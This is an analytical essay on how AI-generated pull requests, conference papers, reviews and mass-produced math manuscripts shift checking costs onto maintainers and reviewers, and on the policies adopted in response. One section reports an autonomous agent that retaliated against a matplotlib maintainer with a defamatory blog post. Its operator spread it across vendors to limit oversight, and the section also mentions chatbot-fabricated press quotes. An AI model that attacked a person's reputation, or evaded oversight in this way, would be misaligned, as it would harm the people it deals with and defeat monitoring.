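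Many agent-written requests take no attention from strangers. In the same data, projects merged 28.3% of requests within a minute, which is too fast for anyone to have reviewed them on the site. About 98% of these came from OpenAI's Codex. The users were probably working on their own projects and had read the code before opening the requests.

The quality of agents' work is also improving. AI World reports that the share of rejected requests fell while agents' contributions to critical projects grew. Miguel de Icaza similarly saw AI-assisted fixes to SwiftTerm go from completely wrong to roughly right in a year. In the earlier worked example, raising the acceptance rate from 10% to 50% turned the project's $20 loss per request into a $20 gain. That assumes someone has half an hour to review each request. SwiftTerm is small enough for de Icaza to read everything, but DataFusion's queue grew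 fastest in the autumn of 2026, when the tools were better than ever.

### AI reviewers

Projects can also use AI to review the pull requests. In February 2025, GitHub released a version of its Copilot assistant that does this. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 maintainers who used it with 1,902 who did not. They used data on about 975,000 pull requests to Python projects from March 2024 to February 2026.

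After adopting Copilot, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. Requests from people rose in the first month but later fell below the number received by maintainers without Copilot. Requests from automated accounts kept rising. Most of these accounts were simple bots that follow fixed rules, so this result is weak evidence about AI agents.

Reviews became faster for people. At any given moment, projects were 4.2% more likely to merge a person's request if Copilot had reviewed it, but 21.5% less likely to merge a bot's. People's requests also added 14% fewer lines. Copilot therefore seems to have made each human contribution easier to handle while attracting more work overall. But maintainers chose when to start using it, and some may have started because they expected a busy period. Xu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by leaving out the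 first request that Copilot reviewed for each maintainer.

People also have to read what AI reviewers write. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by humans, so people had to consider about six AI suggestions for each one they used. In a sample of unadopted suggestions, 28.7% were wrong. Lamb has noticed the opposite problem in DataFusion, where maintainers increasingly approve pull requests apparently just because an agent has approved them. This saves them time but lets worse code into the project.

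### Who pays for each restriction

Many projects now restrict who can send pull requests or how many they can send. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviewed 50 policies, announcements and essays about how agents are changing software collaboration. Restrictions like these were the response that projects most often reported adopting. None of the measurements in these documents tested whether any response improved reviews, but the responses differ in whose attention they take up.

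| Measure | What contributors pay | What maintainers still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on open requests | Waiting, and choosing what to send first | Reviewing what arrives |
| Vouching | Earning a maintainer's trust before sending code | Deciding whom to trust |
| Closing to outsiders | The chance to contribute code | Writing all the code themselves |
| Rule against extractive contributions | Checking and improving their own work | Deciding which requests break the rule |
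| Disclosure of AI use | A line of text, and the risk of refusal | Almost the whole review |
| Human ownership | Understanding, explaining and maintaining the change | Checking that they really do |

GitHub introduced its cap on pull requests in June 2026. Each project sets its own limit and can exempt people it trusts, and requests that an agent opens count towards its user's limit. Like curl's limit of two, the cap makes contributors choose what to send first, so part of the screening happens before a maintainer sees anything. GitHub quotes an AutoGPT maintainer who says the cap has "helped us want to review pull requests again", though GitHub chose favourable comments to quote.

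A cap on each person's open pull requests does little when many people send one each. The Python library click, one of the two projects with the most pull requests labelled as slop, received 291 of them from 256 people. A limit of three per person would have stopped hardly any. GitHub also admits that its cap does nothing about people who send requests to hundreds of repositories. Someone who contributes to 20 projects that each allow three could still have 60 requests open at once. GitHub is considering site-wide limits, which only it could enforce.

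Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. Vouching can save maintainers a lot of time, because one decision about a person covers all their later requests. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* includes a survey of 229 open-source practitioners, in which only 39% said they were likely to require verified identities or endorsements, while 73% would tighten automated tests and 71% would close requests with obvious warning signs without reading them. Those two measures are also among the easiest to introduce.

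Some projects have stopped taking outside code. The drawing library tldraw announced in January 2026 that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders, and the web browser Ladybird now accepts changes only from its maintainers. OpenAI takes no outside code for its Codex agent because writing code "is comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself". If maintainers can generate a change as easily as an outsider can, they lose little code by refusing the outsider's version, but they may still lose the outsider's knowledge of what is going wrong.

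Treude and Baltes describe two proposals to keep that knowledge. Contributors would send a "prompt request" containing instructions for an agent, and the project would generate the code itself. Maintainers would have much less to read before deciding whether an idea is good. Supporters could donate computing credit to pay for the agent. Neither proposal includes an example of a project that already works this way.

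LLVM's rule against extractive contributions comes closest to addressing the actual harm, because it applies when a pull request takes more effort to review than it is worth. But maintainers have to spend some time on a request before they can tell whether the rule applies. LLVM therefore also bans agents from acting in its online spaces without a human's approval, and a breach of that ban can be easier to identify. The Rust programming language project accepts AI-written changes only if contributors have arranged them beforehand, tested them well and disclosed the use of AI. Its reviewers may close other AI-written requests "no questions asked", so they don't have to spend time replying.

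Disclosure alone doesn't achieve much. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most popular repositories, and 51% of those policies require contributors to disclose AI use. In Raskin and colleagues' collection of slop pull requests, contributors disclosed AI use from the start in 13.9% of cases and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. As with curl's form, the least careful contributors have the most reason not to disclose.

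Contributors have to do more under a human-ownership rule, and 74% of the policies require some human involvement. A contributor who has to explain each change, answer questions about it and fix it later cannot responsibly submit 500 changes. In the survey of 229 practitioners, 67% said they were likely to check whether contributors understood what they had submitted. Checking takes time, though, and an agent can also write the explanation. Asking contributors how they use the software may work better than asking about the code, because an agent has less information about that use.

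### Newcomers

GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that restrictions can disproportionately affect first-time contributors who act in good faith. The title refers to 1993, when a steady stream of new users overwhelmed the discussion network Usenet. Until then, Usenet had needed to absorb a wave of new students only each September. GitHub also points out that the effort of contributing used to keep out people with good ideas as well as bad ones, and that many projects had worked hard to reduce that effort.

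Projects were already merging a smaller share of pull requests from one-time contributors before these caps existed. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* tracked 294 widely used repositories and projected their 2023 and 2024 trends into 2025. The merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than projected, at about 41% instead of 50%. For repeat contributors, it was only 3.45% lower.

GitHub's cap came in 2026, too late to have caused the fall. Newcomers' requests may have become worse, or tired maintainers may have become less patient with them. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also has no comparison group unaffected by AI, so something else may also have contributed.

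In the same data, the projects received about 520 more pull requests a week than expected, and about 497 of those came from people who had contributed more than once. That group includes anyone who sent ten AI-written requests in an afternoon. A rule that favours previous contributors should therefore depend on whether the project accepted their earlier work.

A cap of two or three open requests hardly affects a newcomer with one change to offer, but rules based on reputation can shut that person out. Lamb now gives priority to requests from people who use the software, from previous contributors, and from GitHub accounts that are over a year old with a reasonable history, as well as to requests that other contributors have approved. He admits that this creates a "chicken-and-egg problem" but is confident that motivated people will find a way in. He also argues that beginners can now learn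 more from AI tools than from overworked maintainers.

Lamb has a better argument, which is that if a project reviews everything, a careful beginner waits behind hundreds of unread requests, and many never get a useful answer. His first criterion also gives newcomers a fair chance, since anyone who has run into a problem with DataFusion can explain it. Rahman and colleagues' respondents similarly cared more about how a newcomer took part in the current review than about the newcomer's profile. Account age is a much poorer test, because an honest beginner can't change it and a dishonest contributor can prepare accounts in advance. One practitioner quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* warns that people are already building realistic GitHub profiles to slip harmful code into projects.

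Projects that turned casual contributors away would lose little code. In earlier research that Rahman and colleagues cite, casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but supplied only 1.7% of the changes. The greater danger is losing people who would have become maintainers. In another study they cite, about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience put them off contributing. A project that turns newcomers away saves time now but may have fewer people to share the reviewing in a few years.

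### When the agent answers back

Refusing a pull request is usually quick. In Raskin and colleagues' data, only 4.1% of pull request authors protested, for instance by asking a maintainer to reopen the request or denying that they had used AI. But a refusal can lead to much worse, as it did for Scott Shambaugh at matplotlib in February 2026.

The agent that attacked Shambaugh in a blog post was called MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model act on its own through a user's computer and accounts. PC Gamer reports that Shambaugh closed the agent's pull request because it addressed a "Good first issue" that matplotlib had reserved for human contributors. The agent replied with a link to the post, in which it accused him of prejudice. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), Shambaugh wrote that closing the request was routine but the agent's response was not. He called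 the post an "angry hit piece" that attacked his character and was meant to damage his reputation.

Shambaugh thought human readers would probably ask him about the post or look up the original discussion. He worried more about what another AI agent would make of it if it searched for his name. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts that the news site Ars Technica soon published an article containing quotes he had never given. He suspected that the journalists had asked a chatbot for quotes from his blog, which blocks AI systems, and that the chatbot had made some up. Ars Technica later admitted that AI had produced the quotes. By then, closing one pull request had led him to write several long posts and correct the press.

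The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's account, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator did not explain why they had left it running for six days after the attack. Vouching would have stopped the pull request before Shambaugh had to refuse it, but no rule about contributions could have stopped the agent from publishing a blog post. Because the operator stayed anonymous, only Shambaugh's reputation was at risk.

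## Peer review: more papers than reviewers can read

Maintainers can close a pull request without explanation. Authors who submit a paper to a scientific journal or conference expect several experts to read it, judge it and give their reasons. This is peer review, and it depends mostly on unpaid work. Submitting is usually free or cheap, and the reviewers are volunteers, or authors who must review in return for having their own papers considered. Much of the work falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors, as Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

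The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest in machine learning, a field that publishes mainly through conferences. For the 2026 meeting, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four per submission (ICLR, 2026). If a review takes four hours, which is a guess, and reviewers' time is worth $60 an hour, each submission takes about $960 of other people's time, and the whole conference about $18 million.

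Many reviewers are also authors, so the group that creates the extra reviewing work also does it. But an author deciding whether to submit one more paper hardly notices that work. If the organisers spread it evenly over 18,054 reviewers, the author's own share of the $960 would be about five cents.

### Submissions through 2026

| ICLR conference | Submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7,243 | |
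| 2025 | 11,672 | 61% |
| 2026 | 19,525 | 67% |
| 2027 | 55,972 | 187% |

The 2025 figure comes from Paper Copilot, a website that tracks conference statistics. The 2027 figure is second-hand, from a screenshot Hiemstra (2026) posted of a table by the AI researcher Denny Zhou. According to that table, ICLR received more papers for 2027 than for all its earlier conferences combined. Giving each 2027 paper four reviews would take about 53,000 reviewers if each had the same workload as in 2026.

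Other large conferences have grown too. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, when it accepted 5,290 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). In 2026 it accepted 7,896 papers for its main track (Sokolov and Kogan, *NeurIPS 2026*, 2026). If the acceptance rate stayed the same, NeurIPS received about 32,000 submissions that year. ICML, the third of the big machine-learning conferences, received over 24,000 in 2026 (Dudík, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). AAAI, a broader AI conference, received nearly 29,000 for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people.

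AI cannot explain all of the growth in submissions. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* notes that much of the field's growth came before AI tools could contribute much to research. NeurIPS submissions grew by about 18% a year between 2020 and 2025, while machine learning attracted many new researchers and a lot of money.

The jump for ICLR 2027 is harder to explain by growth in the field. If submissions had risen by 67% again, ICLR would have received about 32,700, some 23,000 fewer than it did. The number of researchers is unlikely to have grown that fast in a year. Authors also resubmit papers, and 8,408 were rejected from ICLR 2026 and another 5,042 withdrawn, but resubmissions raised the earlier counts too. AI is therefore the most likely cause of most of the extra papers, although nobody has measured its share. It may also have contributed to the 61% and 67% increases, since authors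 already had ChatGPT by then.

Verma sees a similar trend at many other academic conferences and journals.

### How much more do researchers write with AI?

The best-known evidence comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, who published *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* in *Science* in 2025. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv, which covers biology, and SSRN, which mainly covers social science and law. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024.

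To find AI use, Kusumegi and colleagues compared the words in abstracts written before 2023 with the words GPT-3.5 used when it rewrote those abstracts. They counted an author as an adopter from the first month in which an abstract looked AI-assisted. They then compared adopters' output before and after that month with the output of similar authors who had not adopted AI. They left out the core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research would not distort the result.

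Adopters then posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, at 43.0% to 89.3% depending on the archive. It was 23.7% to 46.2% for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This fits the idea that AI saves the most effort for people who write in a second language.

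These figures don't prove that AI caused the increase. Each paper an author posts is another chance to trigger the detector, so a burst of productivity can itself make someone look like an AI adopter. Researchers may also take up AI just when they have several projects to write up. But the detector misses people who heavily edit AI text, and some of them end up in the comparison group, which would make the estimates too low.

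Even if everyone at a conference adopted AI and wrote 60% more, that would not be enough to nearly triple submissions. But the data cover people who were already posting papers, and end in June 2024, before reasoning models and research agents. Easier writing also brings in people who would otherwise have written nothing.

A later study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), examined about 2.5 million full-text papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences. It treats higher productivity as an established benefit of AI and looks for changes in language, in the diversity of topics and in how papers are organised. Overall, it finds no transformation yet. So researchers may be producing many more papers without a comparable change in what science studies or how.

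### Good prose stops being a good sign

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether reviewers and editors can still judge a paper by its writing. They measured each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same pattern. Complex prose used to be a useful signal because it took skill and care to write, but now anyone can produce it without effort.

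Another possible explanation for the reversal is that reviewers recognise and dislike elaborate AI prose, and mark down papers written in it even when the research is sound. Either way, reviewers can no longer use polished writing to decide which papers deserve their time. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will rely instead on authors' reputations and institutions, which would undo some of the gains AI has brought to researchers outside the established centres.

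Some weak papers are still easy to spot. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with placeholders or "TBD" left where results should be. One states that "all values are simulated placeholder results" and that real outputs should replace them. Shah cautions that these cases don't show whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to deceive.

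Most papers take more work than that to judge. ICLR asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether the finding is new and important. Checking the evidence can take an enormous amount of work, and AI makes it easy to produce what ICLR calls "paper-shaped objects", whose authors may be unable to verify any of the main claims. Even when everything in a paper is correct, reviewers still have to judge its novelty and importance, and ICLR thinks current AI systems have poor taste in research questions.

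Papers that pass review then compete for readers. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted 19,603 main-track papers in 2026. Spending 20 minutes on each would take one person more than three working years. Sokolov and Kogan write for Nebius, which rents out computing power. The company asked a panel of its specialists to choose 20 papers from NeurIPS.

### Fees and delays as prices

Economists had considered how to discourage weak submissions before AI was writing papers. In *Are Delays in Academic Publishing Necessary?* (2005), Derek Leslie argued that slow journals do some good, because an author who has to wait months for an answer is less likely to send a top journal a paper with little chance of acceptance. A submission fee has the same effect.

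Take an author who has already written a paper. Let *p* be the chance that the journal accepts it, *V* what acceptance is worth to the author, *f* the fee, *T* the waiting time in months and *d* what each month of waiting costs. Submitting pays if

*pV* > *f* + *dT*, or *p* > (*f* + *dT*)/*V*.

The right-hand side is the author's break-even rate. Without a fee or a wait it is zero, so every paper is worth a try.

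Suppose acceptance is worth $5,000 to an author and there are 100 papers. Twenty are strong, with a 60% chance of acceptance each, 30 are middling, with a 20% chance, and 50 are weak, with a 3% chance. If submission is free and the answer immediate, authors submit all 100, and reviewing them costs $96,000 at $960 each. With a $200 fee, a paper needs a 4% chance of acceptance to break even, so authors don't submit the 50 weak ones. That saves $48,000 of reviewing, but those authors lose an average of 1.5 acceptances in total, worth $7,500.

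A four-month wait that costs authors $50 a month has the same effect on submissions as a $200 fee. But with the fee, the journal receives $10,000 from the remaining 50 authors and can spend it on something useful, whereas the wait takes $10,000 worth of their time, which nobody gains.

A fee is therefore better than a delay if all authors are alike. Christopher Cotton's *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing* (2013) compares the two for authors who differ in wealth, and shows why a journal might want to use both. Suppose a dollar matters half as much as before to a well-funded professor and four times as much to a student without a grant. Waiting costs each of them $50 a month.

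| Price of submitting | Professor submits if the chance is above | Student submits if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| $200 fee | 2% | 16% |
| $400 fee | 4% | 32% |
| Four-month wait | 4% | 4% |
| $200 fee and two-month wait | 4% | 18% |

The $200 fee doesn't stop the professor from sending weak papers, which have a 3% chance of acceptance. The $400 fee does, but it also stops the student from sending middling ones. A four-month wait stops both authors from sending weak papers, but they still send all their others. A two-month wait combined with the $200 fee has the same effect.

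AI makes delay a weaker deterrent. Waiting deters authors mainly because they aren't allowed to submit the same paper elsewhere in the meantime, but an author with an agent can start on another paper. If a month's delay costs such an author only $10, a four-month wait deters only papers with less than a 0.8% chance of acceptance, while a $200 submission fee still deters all those with less than a 4% chance.

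### IJCAI's $100 fee

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) introduced a fee of $100 per submission for its 2026 meeting, held jointly with the European conference ECAI (IJCAI-ECAI, *Primary Paper Initiative*, 2025). A paper is exempt if none of its authors appears on any other submission to the conference.

The $100 fee would cover only about a tenth of the $960 cost in the example. If acceptance is worth $5,000, the fee would deter people only from submitting papers with less than a 2% chance of acceptance. It would have more effect on someone who used an agent to produce 50 papers, since submitting them all would cost $5,000.

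The proceeds go to reviewers. IJCAI's *Principles of Peer Review and Recognition* promises a full or partial waiver of the conference registration fee to those who review responsibly and on time. The waiver covers only the main conference and reviewers can't transfer it, so a reviewer who can't attend gets nothing. According to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a retrospective on a Chinese technology site, visa problems kept many Chinese researchers away that year.

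IJCAI said it would assess the results. Leiphone reports that Chinese researchers submitted no fewer papers after China's computing federation lowered the conference's ranking. The fee probably didn't deter many of them either.

A conference could also refund the fee for accepted papers, much as recipients could return the attention bonds proposed for email. Submitting a strong paper would then cost less on average than submitting a weak one. With a $200 fee, the expected cost is $80 for a paper with a 60% chance of acceptance and $194 for one with a 3% chance. But the conference would keep the fee for each rejected paper, so authors might suspect it of rejecting papers to make money.

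### Caps on papers per author

For its 2027 conference, ICLR lets each person be an author of at most 20 submissions. Only one of those may be a paper with no author qualified to review.

The first cap affects hardly anyone. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before, and none of them had more than 20 accepted. ICLR finds it hard to imagine how one person could contribute meaningfully to 20 papers, but it set the limit that high because junior researchers can't always control how many papers the head of their group co-authors.

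ICLR had more evidence for the second cap. About 20% of submissions to the 2026 conference had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review (desk rejection), and reviewers accepted the rest about half as often as papers by committee members. These figures don't quite fit ICLR's reported total of 779 desk rejections, because a quarter of 20% of submissions would be about 980 papers. Still, papers in this group clearly did worse on average, although ICLR says many were excellent.

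About 40% of the papers without a reviewer, or 8% of all submissions, had authors who submitted several such papers. The cap would have blocked only some of these, since each author could still submit one. Like the caps on pull requests, it does little when many people each submit one.

Both caps were in force when ICLR received its 55,972 submissions. Authors might have sent more without them, but the total still far exceeded what the reviewers had handled before.

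Authors can also get around the second cap by naming a co-author who is qualified to review but did none of the work. ICLR admits that its rule rewards such "gift authorships" and is looking for them. A reviewer who sells or gives away their name could cover up to 20 papers.

AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, allows 12 submissions per author in 2027, but only three for people who have never had a paper at AISTATS or one of the three big machine-learning conferences. If someone exceeds the limit, AISTATS rejects the extra papers at random. This gives authors a reason to choose their best papers themselves, but a student can lose their only submission because a professor who co-wrote it exceeded the limit.

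ICML's rules address the content of multiple submissions instead of their number. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that authors must cite and discuss their own related submissions as if these were earlier work by someone else. The rule targets people who split one idea into many slightly different papers. Offenders risk having all their papers rejected, including those whose co-authors didn't know about the offence, so group leaders have a strong reason to read what goes out under their names. ICML also asks authors with several papers to rank them, and looks more closely where the ranking and the reviewers' scores disagree. The ranking provides information that reviewers don't have, and takes almost no effort from them or the authors.

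### Making authors review

Conferences can also require people who submit papers to review them. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required everyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers, and each submission needed an author who would review at least three. ICML requires anyone who submits four or more papers to review or help organise the conference. It also gives the top 25% of reviewers free registration.

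An author who reviews three papers supplies three of the four reviews that one submission uses. The requirement therefore makes up for most of the reviewing time that a submission takes, and the supply of reviews grows with the number of papers. But the requirement can't ensure that the reviews are good. A newcomer may not know enough to recognise a common error in an experiment, and someone who reviews only to avoid a penalty has little reason to try hard.

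In response, ICLR and ICML can desk-reject the papers of authors who fail to do their reviews, and NeurIPS has a similar rule for poor reviewing. In 2026 NeurIPS extended its rule to area chairs, who supervise the reviewers and recommend decisions, as one of the changes in *Refining the Review Cycle*. Enforcing these rules requires someone to assess the reviews, and this usually falls to the area chairs.

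### Rejection before review

Desk rejection saves reviewers' time only if the organisers can find bad papers with little effort. For its 2026 conference, ICLR searched submissions for references to publications that don't exist, a common sign of unchecked AI text. Software compared each reference with publication databases and the web, but it made many mistakes, such as when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked each flagged paper before ICLR could reject it. The authors could have checked their own references in much less time.

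NeurIPS went further in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view instead of reporting results. It required people to write the text themselves and use AI only for small changes such as copy-editing. Sokolov and Kogan report that the organisers checked the submissions for AI text and desk-rejected 178 of 969. The organisers also asked for evidence that people had been substantially involved in writing 123 of the submissions.

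This puts the burden of proof on authors, who know how they wrote the paper. But the check is for AI wording, and a good argument can be written in AI wording, especially by someone who struggles with English. Such a rule is perhaps most justified for position papers, because they offer little besides an argument and AI can produce arguments in any quantity.

arXiv, which has no peer review but uses volunteer moderators to screen what people post, had the same problem. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and that most of them were little more than annotated bibliographies. It described the change as stricter enforcement, since moderators had always accepted such papers at their own discretion.

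The rule saves arXiv's moderators a lot of time, but it shifts part of the work to peer reviewers at journals and conferences. An author who only wanted to put a survey online now has to ask several experts to read it first. Some authors will give up or post the survey on their own website, where it takes time only from people who choose to read it.

Authors can also use AI to find faults before they submit. Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool to ICLR authors for a week in September 2026, and only the authors saw the comments. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports results from earlier trials. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results ran new experiments because of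 its comments.

These answers come only from authors who chose to respond, but when an author fixes an error, four reviewers don't have to find it. The tool doesn't reduce the number of papers, and might increase it if it encourages authors to submit work they would otherwise have abandoned.

### The cost to younger and poorer researchers

Restrictions make it harder for some good researchers to publish. ICLR acknowledges that its caps could hurt established researchers from other fields, who don't count as qualified reviewers, and junior researchers with several good papers rejected by earlier conferences after poor reviews. Fees hurt people without funding, as the student example showed. Research funders that limit grant applications face similar complaints.

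IJCAI's exemption partly addresses the objection to fees. An independent researcher with one paper pays nothing, while a large laboratory pays for almost everything it submits. A conference could also waive the fee for students or for authors from poor countries, though it would need to check who qualifies. Someone with a few good papers and no funding would still be at a disadvantage.

ICLR's main reply is that changing nothing would hurt far more authors. This is persuasive because early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, so they save time when fewer weak papers arrive. They also depend most on careful reviews, since an unfair rejection does more harm to a student with no publications than to a professor with 30.

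Doing nothing can also hurt newcomers. If reviewers have too many papers and can no longer judge them by their prose, they may favour famous names and universities, as Kusumegi and colleagues fear. Hiding authors' names from reviewers helps, but many post their papers online under their names. A cap at least guarantees that a newcomer's single paper can enter the queue.

ICLR's rule is still cruder than it needs to be, because it depends on who the other authors are. A new researcher can submit up to 20 papers with the help of a senior colleague, but only one without it. AISTATS's limit of three for newcomers seems fairer, because it leaves room for a small backlog without letting anyone send dozens.

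### Reviews written by AI

Reviewers can also use AI to save time, but the burden then falls on authors. An author may spend months on a paper and receive comments that no expert has thought about, yet still have to answer them because the decision on the paper depends on the response.

Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated in November 2025 that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated. If those reviews were distributed at random among papers with four reviews each, about 61% of papers would have received at least one. Detectors make mistakes, and Pangram has an interest in showing that AI text is common, but the problem was large enough for authors to notice.

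ICLR (2025) responded that reviewers who use AI must disclose it and are responsible for what the AI writes. The organisers ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had classed as entirely AI-written. Area chairs then considered this along with other signs of poor quality. ICLR did not want to punish reviewers with sound judgement who had used AI to improve their wording.

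The conferences now have different rules on using AI in reviewing. NeurIPS bans it outside one experiment, while ICLR allows it with disclosure. ICML used two policies in 2026, one that banned AI and one that allowed limited help. Authors could insist on the ban for their own papers, but ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* required authors who did this and also reviewed to be willing to follow the ban themselves. In March 2026 ICML rejected about 500 papers because their designated reviewers had used AI despite being under the ban.

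ICML also assigned some reviewers and papers to the two policies at random. Dudík reports that the choice of policy made almost no difference to final decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

This doesn't show that AI has no effect on reviews, because the two groups may have used it at more similar rates than the rules suggest. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one use that the policy did not allow. Only 1,486 of the 17,000 reviewers answered, and the true rates could be higher or lower. The reported results also don't include how much time reviewers saved, which would be the main benefit. If reviewers saved many hours without changing the decisions, and their comments were as useful to authors, the permissive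 policy would be the better one.

An earlier trial, at ICLR 2025, had more encouraging results. An AI system read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews written by people and privately pointed out vague comments, misunderstandings and rude remarks to the reviewers. About 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews, and independent readers found the revised reviews more informative. This use of AI took slightly more of the reviewers' time and gave authors better reviews, so it shifted the burden from authors to reviewers, the opposite of what an AI-written review does.

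Two other conferences have tested AI alongside human reviewers. For its 2026 conference, AAAI added one AI review without a rating to the two human reviews in the first round, and people made all the decisions. NeurIPS designed a trial for 2026 that compares reviews written without AI, with a model and little guidance, and with a model and more structured guidance. Area chairs judge the reviews without knowing which kind is which. This trial should show more about review quality than the ICML trial, because the system records how each reviewer actually uses the model.

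For 2027, ICLR has made AI-written reviews more work than ordinary ones. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses AI to write or edit a review to also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. Reviewers who use AI for the original assessment, or whose final review differs substantially from that assessment, risk having their own papers rejected. Authors can ask an AI model for its opinion themselves, and the policy suggests that reviewers skip the model because authors are "much more interested in your unedited thoughts".

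## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts: who checks the proofs

Journals and conferences decide who reads each paper they receive. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI bypassed them by posting 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub, so mathematicians had to decide among themselves who would read which ones. An unreleased model had produced solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given it about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it produced such results for roughly one in eleven. Dent (2026) adds in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

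*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues put the cost of that, very roughly, at between $100 and $1,000.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Nobody could have read more than a small part of the 722 manuscripts in a day, so having only three withdrawals doesn't show that the error rate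 is low.

### How Lean moves checking to the producer

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes as a programming language and proof assistant. An ordinary paper leaves out steps that its author expects readers to fill in, and a reviewer has to fill them in to find out whether they hold. Lean allows no such gaps:

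1. The author writes the theorem's statement as code, using definitions from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean, and adding any that are missing.
2. The author writes the proof as code too. Each step must follow from the definitions, or from theorems already proved, by fixed logical rules.
3. Lean checks every step. If one fails, the proof does not compile, which means that Lean rejects it.

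To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author starts with two numbers, 2*a* and 2*b*, and has to supply a number whose double is their sum. The author supplies *a* + *b*, and Lean confirms that 2(*a* + *b*) equals 2*a* + 2*b*. Lean would reject the proof if the author supplied *a* − *b* instead. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, points out that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

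A reviewer can spend weeks looking for a mistake in a long proof. With Lean, the producer uses computing time to write a much more detailed proof, and the reader only has to run a program to check it. A working test similarly saves time for the recipient of a security report. The producer doesn't have to be a large company, since Taylor has published instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own papers.

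Running the program occasionally requires a powerful computer. Xena's author tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so it paid for that part of the checking as well.

### What Lean leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they care about. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The statement in the example is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

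A mathematician who knows Lean can spot that mistake at a glance. Other statements take much longer to check because they depend on definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to understand what it proved take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Reading them at a minute per line would take 93 hours. Xena's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

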